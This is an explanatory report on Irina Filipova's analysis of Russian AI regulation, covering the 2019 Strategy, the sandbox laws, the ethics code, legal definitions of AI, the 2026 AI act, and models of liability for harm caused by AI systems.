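# Irina Filipova on Russia's AI strategy and AI legislation

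## Who is Irina Filipova, and how does she assess Russia's AI strategy, legal experiments and ethics code?

Irina Filipova is a Russian legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). She is an associate professor in the department of labour and environmental law at Lobachevsky State University of Nizhny Novgorod and heads a research centre for AI regulation at Samarkand State University in Uzbekistan. Her main work on AI regulation is a textbook for master's students, Filipova (2025), *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"). The textbook has had three editions (2020, 2022 and 2025) and accompanies a course that her faculty has taught since 2020. About 2,700 people took an online version of the course between 2021 and 2023.

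Begishev and Tomashevski (2025), two legal scholars in Kazan, reviewed the third edition of her book in *New studies on the legal regulation of artificial intelligence*. They call her one of the best-known researchers in the field, in Russia and abroad, but complain that her own view of the basic principles of AI regulation stays unclear. This is partly because the book is a survey. Its lectures cover both settled matters and other authors' views on unsettled questions, so a sentence in it is often someone else's opinion.

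### Decrees, orders, laws and codes

Russia had no general law on AI in the years the textbook covers. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed one only on 8 July 2026. Until then, the state relied on a presidential strategy, a government plan and two laws setting up experiments, while companies signed an ethics code. These documents differ greatly in legal force.

A federal law needs votes in both houses of parliament and the President's signature, and it binds everyone in the country. The President alone can issue a decree, which also applies nationwide but may not contradict the Constitution or a federal law. A decree's effect depends on its contents. A strategy approved by decree, for example, sets goals and deadlines for ministries but requires very little of private companies. A government order (*rasporyazhenie*) ranks lower. The government uses orders for current business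 and issues resolutions (*postanovlenie*) to make general rules. A voluntary code commits only the organisations that sign it, and as Filipova points out, breaking one brings no legal liability.

Filipova calls regulation soft when a state relies mainly on strategies and on companies regulating themselves, as in the United States. She calls it hard when a state relies on binding rules backed by coercion, and her example is the European Union's 2024 AI regulation. She describes China's model as a hybrid, in which the state makes binding rules for single sectors or narrow questions. She declines to name a best model because she thinks the choice depends on each country's values and legal system.

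She also grants both camps their main point: strict rules slow the technology down, and soft rules won't protect people from its risks. Her cautionary tale about overdoing it is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited vehicles in towns to two miles an hour behind a man with a red flag. In her telling the act destroyed the English car industry and let France and Germany pull ahead. (The act came some twenty years before the petrol car, so the history is shakier than the moral.)

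### Three stages

Filipova divides Russian regulation into three stages. In the first, from 2016 to 2019, the state wrote programmes. In a 2016 resolution, the government called for new technologies that would win Russian companies a leading place on world markets, and for the gradual removal of legal barriers in their way. A strategy for the information society and a "Digital Economy" programme followed in 2017 with much the same aim. In 2018 the President set a target for half of all enterprises to be introducing technological innovations by 2024.

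In the second stage, from about 2020 to 2024, the state built a legal framework. In the third, from about 2025 to 2030, she expects it to add a comprehensive system of rules within that framework. Her division draws heavily on the government's own timetable, since 2024 and 2030 are the deadlines in the national strategy.

### The 2019 Strategy and its 2024 amendment

That strategy is the National Strategy for the Development of AI to 2030 (the 2019 Strategy). The President of the Russian Federation (2019) approved it by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019. The decree took effect the same day and required the government to find budget money for the work and report to the President every year.

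Filipova treats the decree as the foundation of Russian AI regulation. It gave the state until 2024 to create the legal conditions that the Strategy's tasks required, and until 2030 to build a flexible system of rules that keeps people safe while stimulating the technology. The state was to do this by removing administrative barriers, setting common standards and creating experimental legal regimes, also known as regulatory sandboxes, which temporarily relax some ordinary rules so that people can try a technology out. In her view, such strategies generally only set a direction, and a country still has to adapt laws that it wrote without AI in mind. She thinks a strategy has a chance of succeeding only if it takes account of the technology's risks.

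The President amended the Strategy on 15 February 2024. TASS, the state news agency, reported about 40 pages of changes and quoted one of the stated reasons, the "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning sanctions. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, count 28 areas for regulation in the amended text, up from 9, and ten new definitions of terms such as large generative models. Filipova picks out the provisions on computing infrastructure and on developers' access to data.

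Filipova is wrong that the amendment introduced the principle of technological sovereignty, which she explains as reliance on domestic technology. CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), a summary that a Georgetown University research centre published within three weeks of the decree, already lists it among the Strategy's principles. TASS also reported in 2019 that the Strategy was meant to secure the country's technological independence, and Filipova's own list of principles from the government's 2020 plan includes technological sovereignty. The amended text, as Begishev and Tomashevski quote it, calls for preferential use of Russian AI and, in the long term, for AI that runs on Russian hardware and software. Sanctions may well have given the existing principle more weight.

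### The 2020 Concept

The government issued its plan for regulating AI and robotics to 2024 (the 2020 Concept) as Order No. 2129-r on 19 August 2020. According to Filipova, its three main tasks were to lay the foundations for rules that encourage the technology, to find the legal barriers that hold it back in different parts of the economy, and to build a national system of standards and conformity assessment.

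The Concept's principles also put encouragement first. The government reserved restrictive rules for uses with an objectively high risk of harm, and it wanted more self-regulation, including ethics codes. Under the Concept's ethical principles, human wellbeing and safety should outweigh other aims. AI systems (programs or machines that carry AI) should stay under human control as far as their required autonomy allows, which leaves developers a good deal of room.

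The drafters wanted to balance the interests of individuals, society, the state, developers and consumers. They admitted that ideas of the right balance still differed considerably, and that this was itself a problem. Filipova repeats the admission without saying where she would strike the balance, so the reviewers' complaint seems fair here. Elsewhere in the book she lists four principles for AI law, which she attributes to other legal scholars: priority for human rights and security, transparency, equal access, and a person's right to refuse to deal with AI. Her own contribution is to put humanism and respect for human dignity above all four. Nobody in the debate is likely to dispute that, and it doesn't settle much.

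Neznamov and colleagues write that the government had carried out more than half of the Concept's provisions by late 2024, just before the document expired. They don't explain how they counted, and "more than half" could mean 55% or 90%. The 2019 Strategy had also set 2024 as the deadline for creating the necessary legal conditions, so even by this favorable estimate, some of the work was late.

### The Moscow experiment and the sandboxes

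Russia's first law aimed at AI was Federal Law No. 123-FZ of 24 April 2020 (the Moscow experiment law). It set up a five-year special regime in the capital that, according to Filipova, let companies develop AI systems and put them to use faster. She has criticised its definition of AI. The practical attraction was data, as Neznamov and colleagues report that participants get access to anonymised datasets for building their products. They add that the city was to make products with a proven benefit mandatory in Moscow, after which other regions could copy them.

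The five years ran out in mid-2025. Neither Filipova, writing at the start of that year, nor Neznamov and colleagues, writing in the summer, report what the experiment produced. They give no participant numbers, products or evaluation, and they don't mention whether the special regime ended on schedule. Parliament amended the statute in August 2024 to let the Moscow government assemble regional datasets, to which local data holders must contribute. Filipova notes that the new version takes effect on 1 September 2025, which is after the five years were up. Lawmakers apparently meant the data provisions to outlive the experiment.

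The other law, Federal Law No. 258-FZ of 31 July 2020 (the sandbox law), allows experimental legal regimes for digital innovation across the country. Filipova says it is meant to give room to promising technologies that existing law doesn't yet cover well enough. The government decides which technologies qualify, and the Ministry of Economic Development keeps a public register of the regimes outside finance. Filipova borrows a scale from a 2024 UNESCO paper that ranks nine approaches from softest (general principles) to hardest (legal liability with sanctions), with sandboxes as the third softest.

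Neznamov and colleagues counted 16 regimes in 2025, most of them in transport and health. Three deal with driverless vehicles. One allows the technology company Yandex to test cars on public roads in parts of Moscow, in the technology town of Innopolis and in the Sirius territory on the Black Sea, as long as a test driver sits in a front seat. At Innopolis and the Skolkovo innovation centre, the cars may run with nobody inside while a human operator supervises remotely. Another regime covers driverless lorries on the motorway between Moscow and Saint Petersburg and on two other roads. Its participants include the truck maker KAMAZ and two large retail groups.

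This shows that companies used the law, which doesn't always happen with sandboxes, but not what anyone learned from it. Neznamov and colleagues give no figures for accidents or distances driven. The federal law that would set permanent rules for driverless vehicles was still a draft in mid-2025, more than three years after the government set up the first of these regimes in March 2022. Parliament did draw one lesson in 2024, when it amended the sandbox law to add insurance and a procedure for investigating harm. Filipova describes both experimental laws more than she judges them.

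### The ethics code and the case against it

The 2019 Strategy also called for national ethical principles. The AI Alliance, a group of large companies that includes Sber (the Sberbank group), Yandex and VK, worked with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center to write them up as the AI ethics code. Filipova writes in her chapter on Russia that the code was signed in November 2021 at a Moscow forum on AI ethics, but in footnotes elsewhere she dates it to 26 October 2021. The October date seems correct, since she takes it from the alliance's own site.

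The code puts people's interests and rights first and makes humans answerable for what AI systems do. Signatories should use AI where it benefits people and be truthful about its abilities and risks. They also agree to put developing the technology ahead of competing with each other. On 13 March 2024 Sber, Yandex, MTS AI and several universities added a declaration on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. It recommends, for example, that developers bring in experts from different fields to check what their systems produce, and that services disclose their use of generative AI to users where it isn't obvious. A set of principles for general-purpose robots and a "white book" on AI ethics followed in December 2024.

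Filipova thinks ethics codes do some good. They draw public attention to the problems, and the arguments around them help people agree on positions that can later go into technical standards and laws. But she also writes that the codes in essence show that large developers want to push back the creation of laws that would restrict them. In her chapter on Russia, she says this in her own voice, without a footnote. In the general chapter, she relies on other people's work to make the case. She reports that a growing number of researchers think ethical norms cannot be enough, and cites a 2018 article by Paul Nemitz on the conflict of interest between corporations and society. She adds that big companies welcome, and sometimes pay for, debates that conclude that ethics is enough.

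Neznamov and colleagues, who all work at Sberbank, a founder of the alliance, come closest to replying to Filipova, though they don't mention her or her charge. They present the code as one part of a hybrid system, alongside laws and technical standards, that balances innovation against the protection of the public. They say openly that it is non-binding and that companies are free to join or stay out. They find it encouraging that, in surveys they cite, the share of AI developers who see regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. But if fewer than a quarter of developers see regulation this way, sparing them is a weaker reason for holding back binding rules.

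Who is right? Filipova names no Russian bill that companies stopped or delayed by pointing to the code, so her claim about motive is an inference from their interests. Her own narrative also cuts against it a little. She recounts that members of the Federation Council, the upper house, proposed writing parts of the code into law within two months of the signing, and she presents two statutes of 2023 as the result. One of them obliges websites to tell users when they employ recommendation algorithms and to publish the rules by which these work, and it lets the communications regulator Roskomnadzor block sites that don't comply. That is hard law on a subject close to the code's promise of transparency, less than two years later. (The other statute is about ships without crews, and its connection with the code is difficult to see.)

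However, Neznamov and colleagues mention that an association of AI companies drafted the successor to the 2020 Concept. An industry that writes the first draft of the government's regulatory plan has less need for an ethics code to avoid legislation, but it clearly has the influence that Filipova worries about.

### Closer to the American approach

Filipova sums up the Russian approach in five characteristics:

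- It puts people first conditionally, in that the state declares human rights a priority.
- It proceeds sector by sector, which she calls "vertical" regulation, as against a "horizontal" set of rules for all fields.
- It is soft, and starts from the wish to help AI develop and to remove barriers.
- It takes account of risk.
- It makes wide use of self-regulation.

Filipova describes American regulation in almost the same terms, as conditionally human-centred, soft, attentive to risk and reliant on self-regulation, which she attributes to the influence of the technology giants. But Russia regulates by sector, while the United States has a "patchwork quilt" of separate acts with many gaps. The reasons for soft regulation also differ slightly, because the United States wants to keep a lead that Russia doesn't have. She concludes that Russia's approach is by many measures closer to the American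 one than to the European or Chinese one. She writes that neither country is in a hurry to make law, for fear of hindering the technology.

Filipova (2024) rated the European AI rules as the most complete in the world because they cover all types of AI systems outside the military and get stricter as the risk rises. She made this assessment in a journal article, *Artificial intelligence, robot and neurotechnologies*, which she finished before the EU had adopted its AI regulation.

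Russia is harder to distinguish from China. In the same article, she describes Chinese rules as narrow acts on particular questions, which appear faster than European ones because fewer bodies have to agree. This is also vertical regulation, and the textbook uses China as the model of it. Russia would belong with China if she grouped countries only by this sector-by-sector method, so her scheme must separate them by how much of their regulation is binding. By that measure, Russia at the start of 2025 looked more like the United States, because it had codes and declarations but only a few narrow statutes.

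Neznamov and colleagues call the Russian model "horizontal rather than vertical", by which they mean that it reaches across all sectors of the economy. Filipova uses the opposite label, but they agree with her that Russia had no general AI law and had chosen not to follow the EU.

Filipova thought that growing awareness of AI's risks, some of which she regards as existential for humanity, might gradually move Russia from ethical codes towards binding law. At the start of 2025 she saw little sign of this shift in the government's plans, apart from a draft Digital Code that could tighten regulation somewhat if it ever passed.

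## How does Filipova think the law should define artificial intelligence?

Engineers don't agree on what artificial intelligence is. In her 2024 article, Filipova says this is because developers often reject each other's definitions and the technology keeps gaining new properties. She groups the definitions as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig do in their textbook: AI may mean systems that think like people, act like people, think rationally or act rationally.

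She thinks lawyers need a definition anyway, because AI is entering people's lives, often without their wanting it, and the law has to protect them from the risks. In her view, lawmakers must clearly understand what something is before they can regulate it. This applies to a general law on AI. A narrower statute can do without a definition of AI, since a rule on recommendation algorithms only needs to define those algorithms.

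In the textbook, Filipova distinguishes several meanings of "artificial intelligence". It can refer to a particular AI system, the model inside it, the technologies that developers use to build it, or the whole field of research. She takes the distinction between a model and a system from the EU's 2024 regulation, under which a model becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Her own definition describes the system, which seems the right choice for a lawyer because people can own, sell or switch off a system.

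### The Moscow law's definition

The Moscow experiment law of 2020 starts from the technology instead. Its definition has three parts:

- AI is a set (*kompleks*) of technological solutions. The set includes communications infrastructure, software, and processes and services for handling data and finding solutions.
- The set makes it possible to imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and the search for solutions without an algorithm fixed in advance.
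- In specific tasks, it produces results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity.

In the 2024 article, Filipova says a definition should be clear and should explain the essence of what it defines. She writes that the Moscow definition is hardly optimal by that standard.

She doesn't say which words she objects to, but several parts of the definition are open to objection. If the set includes infrastructure, it is unclear where one AI stops and the next begins, and a data centre or a network might count as part of it. The law gives two examples of cognitive functions but no full list. The third part excludes very little by itself, because a pocket calculator also matches human results in arithmetic.

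Filipova is milder in the textbook, where she traces the wording to an older Russian term, "software and hardware complex", which she treats as equivalent to "AI system". She concludes that legal definitions of AI, including the Moscow one, are based on the system. This is generous to the drafters, because a software and hardware complex is a machine with its programs, whereas the Moscow law's set also includes services and networks.

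### The European alternative

Filipova rates the EU's draft definition higher. It describes a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and can, for explicit or implicit goals, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment.

Filipova calls this definition fairly successful, though not flawless. Her evidence is its similarity to the one in the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. But similarity may only show that one set of drafters copied another. (She also credits the wording to the European Commission's draft of April 2021. It actually comes from the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023. The Commission had defined AI as software built with techniques on an attached list.)

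In 2019, a group of experts wrote a definition of AI for the European Commission. Filipova finds it overloaded, but she likes that it described AI systems as choosing the best action for reaching a goal. To her this is rationality, the quality at the root of an ideal concept of intelligence. The later EU text dropped it.

The definition the EU adopted in 2024 still leaves out rationality. It adds that a system may adapt after deployment, and that it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, which covers text and images.

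### Her own definition

Filipova builds her definition from the words "intelligence" and "artificial". They give her two main features, which she calls "superfeatures", and each contains several smaller ones.

Filipova describes an intelligent system as one that can interpret outside data correctly and adapt to new situations. Two abilities make this possible. Rationality is the ability to choose the best available solution. Creativity is the potential to make something new, and it rests on learning, including learning without a teacher. Self-learning goes with autonomy, the ability to act partly or completely without human intervention.

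The other main feature is artificial origin, which means that people or another AI system created the system. She expects AI systems to create other AI systems more and more often. Under this feature she includes a software component, the ability to exist in virtual space, and the ability to join with physical machines or take control of them.

She therefore defines an AI system as an artificially created system that shows rationality, creativity and autonomy in its decisions, can act in virtual space and can influence the physical world.

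The 2025 textbook has almost the same sentence but lists the ability to learn first, as a separate condition, whereas in 2024 learning only supported creativity. The 2025 definition apparently excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, even though Filipova classes it as the simplest kind of AI. She describes it as a "reactive" system that forms no memory and doesn't draw on past experience, and it is hard to see how such a system could learn.

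She adds three properties that separate an AI system from an ordinary information system. The AI system's developers used a huge amount of data or specialist knowledge, the system can create new knowledge while it works, and its results are to some degree uncertain. These properties come from a 2024 proposal by the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers. She leaves the third out of her own definition, though it would be useful there because unpredictable results are one reason AI is hard to regulate.

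### Robots and systems without bodies

Filipova divides AI systems by form into cyber-physical systems, which have a body, and virtual systems, which have no body and aren't tied to the hardware they run on. A driverless car is cyber-physical, and a voice assistant is virtual. She admits in the textbook that the division is rough, because every program needs a machine to run on and every robot needs software.

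Robots are easier to define than AI, in her view, and people used to argue about the word mostly because they confused the two. A Russian technical standard of 2016 describes a robot as a device with at least two programmable axes of movement and some autonomy, which can move in its surroundings to carry out tasks. She distinguishes three generations of automatic robot:

- Program robots follow a fixed program and do only routine work.
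- Adaptive robots also repeat the same tasks but can adjust to different conditions.
- Intelligent robots contain elements of AI and can handle a growing range of tasks, some of them creative.

Only the third generation counts as AI. So some robots are not AI systems, and many AI systems are not robots.

Filipova thinks lawmakers will need to pay more attention to the peculiarities of virtual systems than to those of robots. People can physically isolate a robot, but a virtual system has no body to isolate and can still affect the physical world through other machines. Two Russian draft laws, from 2016 and 2021, would have set special rules only for robots, but neither was approved. Filipova reports that some researchers, especially since the late 1980s, have held that only a robot can become a full artificial intelligence, because it has a body and senses. She thinks this view is losing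 ground, since a clever enough virtual system could borrow bodies when it needed them.

### Weak and strong AI

The textbook also uses the standard classification of AI by ability. Weak (or narrow) AI handles one task or a fairly small range of tasks, strong (or general) AI matches human intelligence, and superintelligence exceeds it. At the start of 2025, Filipova wrote that strong AI did not yet exist, but that a growing number of developers thought it achievable in the short term.

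Filipova thinks the law should restrict strong AI more tightly than assistants with weak AI. In the 2024 article, she compares the models then in use to cyanobacteria, among the earliest forms of life, and "real" AI to human beings. But she adds that much more complex systems were already appearing, and that their use carried existential risks for humanity. She wanted lawmakers to take this into account before strong AI arrived, and expected public debate about regulating the development of AI as well as its use.

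Filipova's reason for strictness is sound, but she describes strong AI as conscious, and no regulator has a test for consciousness. That makes it a poor legal boundary. An unconscious system could also be just as dangerous, since the danger comes from what a system can do. A legal threshold based on measured abilities would serve her purpose better.

### A factory robot, a spam filter and a chatbot

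Three ordinary cases show how much the Moscow definition differs from Filipova's. She rules out robots with fixed programs but doesn't otherwise work through these cases. The answers below are interpretations of the two texts, not court decisions.

Neither definition covers a factory robot that welds the same seam all day, because it follows a preset algorithm and replaces manual labour more than thought. Filipova would place it in the first generation of robots.

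A spam filter that has learned from millions of sorted emails probably meets the Moscow definition. It imitates a cognitive function, recognition, without a complete set of rules from a programmer, and it sorts mail about as well as a person. A filter that uses a handwritten list of banned words is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether "including self-learning" is a requirement or just an example. The learned filter fits Filipova's definition less well. It learns, works by itself and in a loose sense picks the best answer, but it creates only a label. It also has little influence on the physical world, whereas an effect on a virtual environment is enough to satisfy the EU's definition.

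Applied strictly, the creativity condition would exclude some of the systems that Filipova most wants the law to cover. Excluding spam filters would do little harm, but a program that rejects job applicants also produces only a label or a score. The textbook, quoting the European Commission, lists discrimination in hiring among the harms that justify regulating AI.

The chatbot, which is built on a large language model, fits the Moscow definition because it holds a conversation, writes new text and gives answers comparable to a person's. It also fits Filipova's definition if learning during training is enough. Whether a system must also keep learning while in use is unclear from her definition, and many chatbots don't change their underlying model as they talk to users. This problem doesn't arise under the EU's definition, in which a system "may" adapt after deployment.

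### Could a court apply "creativity" and "rationality"?

A judge probably couldn't apply Filipova's creativity requirement without more guidance. Creativity means making something new, but the judge would have to decide what counts as new. A chatbot's sentence may be new to its user, new to its developer or absent from the training data, and each would need different evidence. Filipova also uses the idea in two ways. In her definition every AI system is creative, but in her account of strong AI, existing machines lack, among other things, the human ability to put forward creative ideas. If creativity in the definition means that human ability, the definition excludes weak AI.

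Defining AI by its rationality creates a worse problem, because a company whose system made a terrible choice could argue that the system did not choose the best available solution and was therefore not AI. This matters because cases reach court when something has gone wrong. A judge could avoid this problem by asking what the developers designed the system to do rather than how well it did it. The EU's definition already takes this approach by referring to a system "designed to operate" at some level of autonomy.

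"Autonomy" and "infers" aren't precise either, and Filipova wrote her sentence for an academic article, not as a draft clause for parliament. It explains what AI is more clearly than the Moscow definition does, but a judge who used it as a legal test would have to decide how intelligent the machine is.

### The definition in the 2026 AI act

The President signed the 2026 AI act in July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law firm Firm.One (2026) gives the act's definition of AI in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* ("Law on Supporting the Development of AI Technologies"). The definition mostly repeats the Moscow formula, in which AI is a set of technological solutions that makes it possible to imitate human cognitive functions and get results comparable to those of human intellectual activity.

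Lawmakers made two changes to the Moscow law's definition. Results that had to be "at least comparable" to human ones may now be comparable "or exceed them", which means much the same. They also replaced the word "self-learning" with a description, the ability to improve one's own functions independently and to become more accurate by analysing new data. They kept the search for solutions without a fixed algorithm.

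This only partly resolves Filipova's complaint about clarity. The act explains learning better than the Moscow law did but still defines AI as a set of solutions rather than a system. The new wording may even make it harder to classify the chatbot as AI, because a model that only its developer can retrain does not obviously improve itself.

However, the general definition matters less than it seems. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, point out that the act ties its main duties and restrictions to a narrower category, the large foundation model. This is a computer program, or part of one, that meets six conditions:

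- It performs intellectual tasks at a human level or above.
- It uses algorithms and has learned from datasets.
- It finds patterns, provides information, makes decisions or predicts results for goals that a human has set.
- It serves as a basis for other software.
- It has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- People use it for many different tasks.

Here the act comes closer to what Filipova asked for. It identifies a definite object, a program, and a court can check the number of parameters without deciding whether anything is creative. The act covers the chatbot, since the lawyers' examples include ChatGPT and its Russian competitor GigaChat, but it doesn't cover the factory robot or an ordinary spam filter. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), narrow machine learning, such as a website's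 recommendation system, is also outside the act's scope. The same reasoning would exclude a small program for screening job applicants.

Size is also a crude measure of danger, and the definition does not distinguish between weak and strong AI. The condition about human goals could even work against the stricter treatment she wants for strong AI. She would worry far more about a system that set its own goals than about a chatbot, but if the definition is read literally, such a system might not count as a large foundation model.

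## Who does Filipova think should answer for harm caused by AI?

Filipova writes that under Russian law an AI system, however advanced, is always somebody's property. It has no legal personality, which is the capacity of people and companies to hold rights and duties. A victim therefore cannot sue it, and a court has to find a person or a company to hold liable.

The court can apply two main rules from the Civil Code. Ordinarily, whoever causes harm must pay for it unless they prove that they were not at fault. A stricter rule applies to a "source of increased danger", such as a vehicle. The owner must pay even if they were not at fault, and can avoid liability mainly by proving that the victim intended the harm or that it resulted from force majeure, an extraordinary event that nobody could have prevented.

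It is unsettled whether an AI system belongs in the stricter category. Citing the Moscow business-law scholar Laptev's *Понятие искусственного интеллекта и юридическая ответственность за его работу* ("The Concept of AI and Legal Liability for Its Work", 2019), Filipova says a court can decide this case by case. She adds, without a footnote, that a system able to depart from its original program fits the category, though this covers only advanced models, not every phone app that uses some AI. The reasoning is a little odd, because autonomy and danger are different things. An ordinary lorry, for example, is far more dangerous than a chess program that teaches itself.

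Ownership can be complicated too. Filipova reports the civil lawyer Vasilevskaya's view that defining AI as a thing with an AI function confuses the rules for physical objects with those for intellectual property. For example, a company may own a robot but only license the software that steers it.

### The responsibility gap

Courts usually find the responsible person by asking who chose the harmful act, or who could have foreseen and prevented it. When a self-learning system causes harm, there may be no such person, because the system can do things its programmer didn't write, its manufacturer didn't test and its owner didn't order. Lawyers call this a "responsibility gap", and Filipova says the debate about legal personality for AI began with it. She expects more such cases as AI systems spread.

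The gap also exists in criminal law, where Filipova distinguishes four situations:

- Someone made a mistake in building the system, and the mistake led to a crime.
- An intruder broke into the system and changed how it worked.
- Criminals built the system in order to commit crimes.
- A self-learning system itself "decided" on an act that the law treats as a crime.

In the first three cases, the offender is clearly a human. In the fourth, Filipova leaves the question open and reports what others propose. The criminal lawyer Lopashenko suggests a separate "quasi-criminal" law with measures for blocking or destroying dangerous AI systems. Another scholar, Hu, argues that labelling a robot a criminal could express society's condemnation and ease the victims' distress, without releasing its makers or owners from liability. Filipova says that, at present, AI can only be the instrument of a crime.

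Criminal law generally punishes people only for their own guilt, so it can't be used to simply assign responsibility to someone when no one clearly bears it. Civil law is more flexible because it allows courts to order a blameless person to pay.

### One accident, five answers

Filipova's textbook lists five ways of allocating liability for damage. She doesn't test them on a case, so this section uses a hypothetical one. A grocery company owns a delivery robot. One firm built the machine and another wrote the software, which keeps learning from each trip. The robot has learned to save time by squeezing past people at kerbs, and one day it knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist and loses two months' pay. Nobody programmed the robot to do this, and no part of the machine was broken.

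Under Filipova's first option, the owner always pays, so the grocery company compensates the pedestrian. The pedestrian has one obvious defendant and doesn't need to understand the software. She would get a similar result today if a court treated the robot as a source of increased danger. But the company pays for behaviour it could hardly have predicted, while the software firm, which is best placed to make the robot safer, pays nothing unless the company can recover the money from it. The rule also works badly for AI systems without bodies. If someone runs a free AI model on his own computer and it wipes his files, he is both the owner and the victim.

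The second option is an insurance fund. The pedestrian gets her money from the fund, and the company is partly released from liability but has to pay contributions whether or not its robots hurt anyone. Filipova notes that liability can arise here even if the owner is not at fault. The pedestrian no longer depends on the owner being able to pay, which matters more if the owner is a student with a second-hand robot than if it is a company. Contributions are hard to set. If every owner pays the same, careful owners subsidise careless ones, but insurers have little accident history for working out fairer rates. Someone also has to cover harm caused by robots whose owners never paid in, and losses above the fund's limit.

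The third option treats the actions of an autonomous robot as force majeure, so nobody is liable and the pedestrian bears the whole loss. This is the weakest of the five options. Unlike a storm, the robot was on the pavement because the grocery company chose to put it there, knowing that self-learning machines can behave unexpectedly. Elsewhere in the book, Filipova quotes a reply from the scholar Sætra, who argues that people become responsible by deciding to deploy systems they neither understand nor control. The option would also perversely give a company a better defence the less predictable its robot was.

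The third option could also undermine the first. Force majeure is already a defence for the owner of a source of increased danger. If courts accepted a robot's learned behaviour as force majeure, owners would escape liability under the "strict" rule in the cases that create the responsibility gap.

Under the fourth option, whoever caused the harm is liable. The manufacturer pays for a design defect and the developer for a software failure. If the system is self-learning, whoever contributed most to its training pays. This sounds the fairest, and it gives each firm a reason to do its own part well. But the robot had no broken part or obvious bug, so the court would have to measure contributions to its training. The software firm trained the original model, the grocery company supplied thousands of trips, customers gave better ratings to quick deliveries, and pedestrians contributed by stepping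 aside. The largest contributor may not have taught the robot the manoeuvre that caused the injury, and the injured pedestrian might need an expert report to find out whom to sue.

The last option makes the robot itself liable, which requires the law to give it legal personality first. Even if the pedestrian won her case, the robot would have no money to pay her. Lawmakers could require its owner to give it capital or buy it insurance, but then the owner or the insurer would be paying, much as under the first two options. Companies might also use robots, as they sometimes use shell companies, to protect their own assets from claims over risky activities.

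Filipova reports, without giving numbers, that most people support the first option for now, while the second is gaining supporters. To explain the shift, she cites Guerra, Parisi and Pi, who argue that a skilled robot's relationship with its operator differs from that of an ordinary tool with its user. As the robot gets better at making decisions, people have less need and less reason to intervene.

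A law can easily combine the two leading options by making the owner liable and requiring insurance, as many countries do for cars. This would serve the injured pedestrian better than any of the five options alone. The software firm would still need an incentive to improve the robot, which the law could provide by letting the insurer recover its money from the firm when the firm was at fault.

### Insurance inside the sandboxes

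A 2024 amendment to Russia's law on experimental legal regimes, or sandboxes, already requires participants to insure their civil liability for harm to other people and provides for an investigation when harm occurs. If the grocery company ran its robot under such a regime, it would need insurance covering its liability for harm the robot caused.

This is still narrower than the fund in Filipova's second option. Liability insurance covers only what the company legally owes, so someone must first establish that the company is liable. The investigation can help establish what the robot did and why, but someone still has to choose between the two Civil Code rules. Outside the sandboxes, no comparable duty exists for AI systems in general. The 2026 AI act didn't create one because lawmakers had removed the liability rules from the bill.

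Filipova also cites a 2024 article by Litvin, who found that the law had not settled administrative liability, such as fines, within the regimes for driverless vehicles. He discusses a rule that would hold a designated person automatically liable unless that person could show that someone else was to blame. To avoid a fine, the grocery company would then have to prove that the software firm was to blame. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it can get the robot's records much more easily than the pedestrian can. Another author, Lunev, would put offences involving driverless vehicles in the ordinary chapter on traffic offences, but would not allow punishment without fault.

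Begishev and Tomashevski mention a bolder proposal from Belarus, where legal scholars argued in 2022 that the national insurance system should include a compensation fund for harm caused by robots. The scholars also raised the possibility of compulsory insurance for doctors who use "digital assistants". The reviewers think other professions, including lawyers, may come to need similar cover.

### Four kinds of legal status

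Four of Filipova's five liability options treat the AI system purely as someone's property. She thinks this severely limits the answers available as systems become more independent, so she also describes four possible models of an AI system's legal status.

The most conservative option is to treat AI as a "source of increased danger", for which she cites Laptev. Russian law already has this category, so courts could start applying it to AI immediately.

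Under the second model, AI is a special kind of property, comparable to an animal, which belongs to its owner but also acts by itself. Filipova credits the scholars Arkhipov and Naumov with a proposal to recognise advanced AI systems as "property capable of acting autonomously" and to write detailed rules for them. She sees a weakness in the comparison because lawmakers wrote the existing rules on animals mainly with pets in mind, and pets don't normally hurt anyone. The comparison fits less well for a delivery robot that spends all day among strangers.

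In the third model, the AI system becomes an "electronic person", a new kind of legal subject with a status modelled on that of companies. The European Parliament suggested this in 2017 for complex robots that make autonomous decisions. Filipova recounts that the proposal met criticism and that later EU documents generally turned to AI as a whole. She also names Eidenmüller of Oxford, who thinks that a new generation of intelligent robots should be able to own property and make contracts. The pedestrian could then claim compensation from the robot's property, but only if somebody had given it any.

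The fourth model, which Filipova takes from Morkhat, gives AI systems limited legal capacity as "electronic agents". The idea comes from online trade, where programs already deal with each other on behalf of buyers and sellers. An agent would have a few rights and duties without becoming a full legal subject, which Filipova describes as a compromise. Drawing on Channov, she calls such an agent a "quasi-subject".

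The scholars' views don't each fit a single model. Laptev reports that Arkhipov and Naumov, whom Filipova names for the property model, also proposed legal personality for robot agents, an idea he thinks has some basis. Besides the source of increased danger model, Laptev considers how the law might define the legal capacity of robots in the longer term.

None of the four models fully determines who must compensate the victim. The first comes closest because it includes an existing liability rule. The other three define what the system is, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays.

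### Which option does Filipova favour?

She doesn't choose one of the five in the textbook. Begishev and Tomashevski complain that she doesn't make clear which rules should determine liability for the actions of "smart" robots, especially when they cause harm. They add that she had already addressed the subject in two recent articles. Those articles don't answer the question either.

The first of these is the 2024 article in which she also defined AI. In it, Filipova expects regulation in general to follow the EU in grading rules by risk. Such rules set out what a company must do before it puts a robot on the street. They don't settle who pays after an accident, and Filipova proposes no scheme for that in the article.

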